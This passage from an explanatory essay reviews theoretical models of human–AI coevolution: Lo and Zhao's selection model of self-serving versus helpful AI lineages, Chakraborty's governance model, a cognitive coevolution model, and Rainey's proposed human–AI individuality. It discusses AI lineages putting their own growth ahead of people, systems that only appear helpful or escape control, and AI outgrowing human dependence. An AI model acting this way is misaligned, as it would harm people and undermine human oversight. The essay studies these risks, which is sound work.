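If γ is 0.05, Λ is 1, and β₊ and β₋ are both 0.2, the human population shrinks unless f is at least 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. That is nearly twice the 0.20 that selection favours in the best case above. With f at 0.20, growth is 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.07, and the population halves in about ten generations.

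Other parameter values give better results for people. If helpful AI did four times as much good (β₊ = 0.8), people would need a share of only 0.15. Perfect targeting would then be enough, though 90% accurate targeting would not. If AI that didn't help did very little harm (β₋ = 0.04), the population would grow even with no help.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on β₋, which nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao assume that AI harms people whenever it puts its own growth first. This is plausible if AI competes with people for land and electricity, but a system that earns money for its owner's next data centre could be harmless. People would die out only if AI could also outgrow them without relying on them for repairs.

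Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values to see how much the results depended on them. When people offered only restoration and AI couldn't repair itself, selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward worth a fifth of a copy's normal output raised this to 36.4%. The ranges of values are guesses, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

The model also measures success only by the number of people, so a good result in it would not rule out gradual disempowerment.

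### Why people might stop rewarding help

Finding out which systems have helped takes effort, and someone has to do it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI, and that checking a supplier's record costs each of them £10,000 a year. Each hospital that checks encourages suppliers to behave better, which is worth £100 a year to every hospital. Its check is worth £100,000 in total, but the hospital that pays for it gets only £100 of that. Each hospital would therefore save money by leaving the checking to others, but if they all did so, they would all be worse off than if they had all checked.

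Lo and Zhao find the same problem in their model. When everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, people who check always do worse than those who don't, so checking dies out. They assume children inherit checking from their parents, so it would take many generations to disappear. Hospitals and firms could stop checking much sooner, because they can copy a cheaper rival within a year.

With the same values for failures and costs, and no self-repair, if some people targeted their repairs perfectly and the rest repaired systems at random, the first group would have to exceed 71% of people before selection favoured any help. Checking can sustain itself if the people who check keep enough of the benefit, for example because suppliers give better service to customers who monitor them. Even then, enough people have to be checking at the start, because checking brings no benefit while AI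 has no reason to respond to it.

People who depend on AI may also be unable to choose what to repair. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians at airlines and hospitals restored whatever they needed to get planes and patients moving again, without first considering how well the software had served them. If people depended on AI for food and medicine, they would be under even more pressure to restore it regardless of its record. So AI's dependence on people may protect them less as they come to depend more on AI.

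This qualifies H1, because people who can't refuse to repair an AI system would gain little influence from being needed, like workers who can't refuse to work.

People could also try to control which systems spread, but Lo and Zhao find that if people evaluate systems imperfectly, very harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape control.

### When AI can repair itself

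Butler expected machines' dependence on people to protect us until machines could reproduce by themselves. In Lo and Zhao's model, that protection can end well before then. A machine lineage can survive failures by using resources to earn people's help or to make its own repairs, for example through backup data centres that start up automatically. Once self-repair is the more effective use of those resources, selection shifts them entirely to self-repair, and people no longer benefit from them.

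AI can also become less dependent on people by growing in number. Suppose that people target perfectly and AI's capacity to repair itself is a tenth of people's capacity to repair it, so that selection favours helping about 10% of the time. If the number of copies doubles while the number of repair workers stays the same, each copy gets half as much human repair. The ratio hA/hH rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the favoured share falls to 0.2 − 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.4%, even though no AI system has become better at repairing itself. At the pace Epoch AI has estimated for computing power, such a doubling takes about seven months.

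This matters most for physical repairs, since a technician can't replace parts in two data centres at once. A software fix can serve a million copies as easily as a thousand. When Lo and Zhao treat repairs this way, adding copies does not reduce the benefit each one gets from repairs.

Butler's hope is most plausible if AI can't repair itself at all. As the human population shrinks, people can make fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI. The harm to people then falls, and they can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, AI in this position can't drive the human population to zero, but they don't show how far the population might fall.

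If AI can repair itself well enough to outgrow people, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting conditions, in which AI at first helped people too little to sustain them. The human population kept growing while AI was scarce, and a larger population could do more repairs, which gave AI more reason to help. Within ten human generations, AI had become helpful enough to sustain people in 52% of the histories. In one history, five failures during the first human generation slowed AI's growth, and people prospered. In another, AI grew faster because only one failure occurred, and the human population shrank. People could therefore be safer in the long run if AI fails often in its early years.

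Selection might take a long time to produce any of these results. If helping used 5% of a copy's resources and people repaired systems at random, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-serving ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), or 25 years at six months per cycle. But in three simulations where people first enforced helpful behaviour and then gave up control, AI typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its long-run behaviour, or 300 to 1,100 years at the same pace. AI companies can deliberately change their systems far sooner, for better or worse, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out the organisations that build and deploy AI.

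Company records could supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers can use outage logs to see how often systems fail together, although nobody has a record of failures that permanently destroy every copy except those people restore. Engineers could record how much of each recovery happened without human help. The accuracy of targeting is harder to measure, but researchers could check whether customers who suffer an outage return to the suppliers that served them best or to the ones they can't do without.

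### A partnership that depends on rules

Chakraborty (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with another model, largely because it starts from different assumptions. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* describes people and AI as partners who meet each other's needs. People provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI provides services such as prediction and physical help. The model tracks each side's resources, trust and social acceptance, and how freely AI can develop.

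With only one variable, the central equation becomes:

rate of change of x = b − a·x − ν·x³

Here x measures how well the partnership is going, b is outside support, and ν limits runaway growth. The number a is the strength of governance and other restraints minus the strength of the mutual benefit. If a is positive, x settles at the same level from any starting point.

In these examples, b and ν are both 1. If a is 1, x settles at about 0.68. If a is −3, because the mutual benefit is much stronger than the restraints, x can settle at about 1.88 or −1.53, depending on where it started. So closer ties make both a very good and a very bad outcome possible, and stronger rules are needed to rule out the bad one. But if a is 10, x settles at only 0.10, which is safe but of little use to anyone. In Chakraborty's simulations of the full model, too little or too much governance can likewise lead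 to domination, a partnership with few benefits, or AI that has little freedom to develop.

These results depend on the model's assumption that everything in a society moves in whatever direction most quickly raises an overall score that includes safety, mutual benefit and the ability to reverse mistakes. In the model, no firm profits by lowering the score, and no company captures its regulator. Lo and Zhao assume almost the opposite, since their AI lineages help people only when doing so benefits the lineages. Chakraborty's model shows what good governance could achieve, but not whether competing firms and governments would accept it.

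Researchers could test part of the model by measuring trust in AI, its benefits and people's ability to stop using it, before and after countries change their rules. If it is right, places with stronger rules should return to normal more reliably after a shock such as a major AI accident. But comparing countries would be difficult because those that pass strict AI laws also differ in many other ways.

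### When people's thinking and AI develop together

AI might also depend on people's abilities, since people create much of what it learns from. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill built up through experience. In the model, each supports the other. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallised intelligence at about 105, on a scale like that of an IQ test.

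AI can strengthen or weaken the links between these abilities. Its effect, as a share of the maximum, is R⁴/(R⁴ + 1), where R is AI's ability relative to people's. The paper's starting value for R is 0.54, which gives 8% of the maximum effect, compared with 50% if AI and people were equally able. The starting value comes from a 2025 model's test scores, so current models would have a larger effect.

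Suppose AI at its maximum would halve how much reasoning adds to knowledge, perhaps because people stop working things out for themselves. At 8% of that maximum, it would weaken the link by about 4%. With the paper's numbers, reasoning would then fall from 88 to about 84, and knowledge from 105 to about 97. If AI instead strengthened the link by the same proportion, reasoning would rise to about 92 and knowledge to about 112. Jolakoski and colleagues choose the direction of the effect to explore both possibilities, so we can't use the model to predict which one to expect.

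In this model, AI's dependence on people does little to slow the decline in people's abilities. When those abilities fall in the example, AI's ability also falls, from about 52 to 49. But its ability relative to people's hardly changes, so its effect on them hardly changes either. If AI weakens the link enough, people's abilities no longer have a stable level in the model.

Most experiments on how AI use affects people's skills have lasted hours or months, while this model covers decades. A proper test would follow the same people for many years and measure their reasoning and knowledge when they aren't using AI. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of age and education, and account for the possibility that people who reason less well use AI more.

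### Whether people and AI could become one unit

Butler soon took a very different view. In an 1865 essay collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, he argued that machines were extra limbs people had added to their own bodies, rather than separate creatures. If machines are part of us, it makes no sense to ask whether they will be kind to us.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey proposes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that natural selection could act on a person and an AI device as a single unit. Separate organisms have merged in this way before. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and now neither the cell nor its mitochondria can reproduce without the other.

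For selection to act on the pair, the device would have to affect how many children its owner has, and the children would have to inherit it along with their parents' genes. Rainey suggests that a law could require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Families whose devices helped them raise more children would then pass on more copies of both their genes and their devices' contents. The devices would depend on people from the start, and people would come to depend on the devices too.

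Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green. His colleagues grew 60 mixed communities, and every two days they picked 30 of them to found the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over completely. When they chose those closest to an even mix, both colours remained after 35 rounds. So an outside rule can keep two partners together even if one would otherwise displace the other. But for people, 35 rounds would be 35 generations, or nearly a thousand years, and somebody would have to enforce the rule throughout.

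A more immediate problem is that AI doesn't pass from parent to child the way the proposal requires. When a company updates its model, it changes the assistants of millions of unrelated families at once, so a child's assistant may resemble the neighbours' more than the one her parents had at her age. Saved memories and settings could still differ between families. Researchers could test the proposal by checking whether those differences persist across generations and affect how many children people have.

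Carmel, Shavit and colleagues edited the collection that includes Rainey's paper. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), they describe the study of these transitions in humans as "still largely speculative". They gave the last word to the biologist Daniel McShea, who doubts that humans have gone through such a transition or will soon.

If such a union formed, it would probably protect people from extinction, because AI could no longer spread without them. It would not necessarily leave them in control. Human mitochondria have survived inside cells for well over a billion years but have kept only 37 genes, and the cell now makes nearly all the proteins they need. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could alter what the devices pass on to serve their own goals. People would then go on having children, but each generation would inherit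 a device designed by somebody else to influence how they think.
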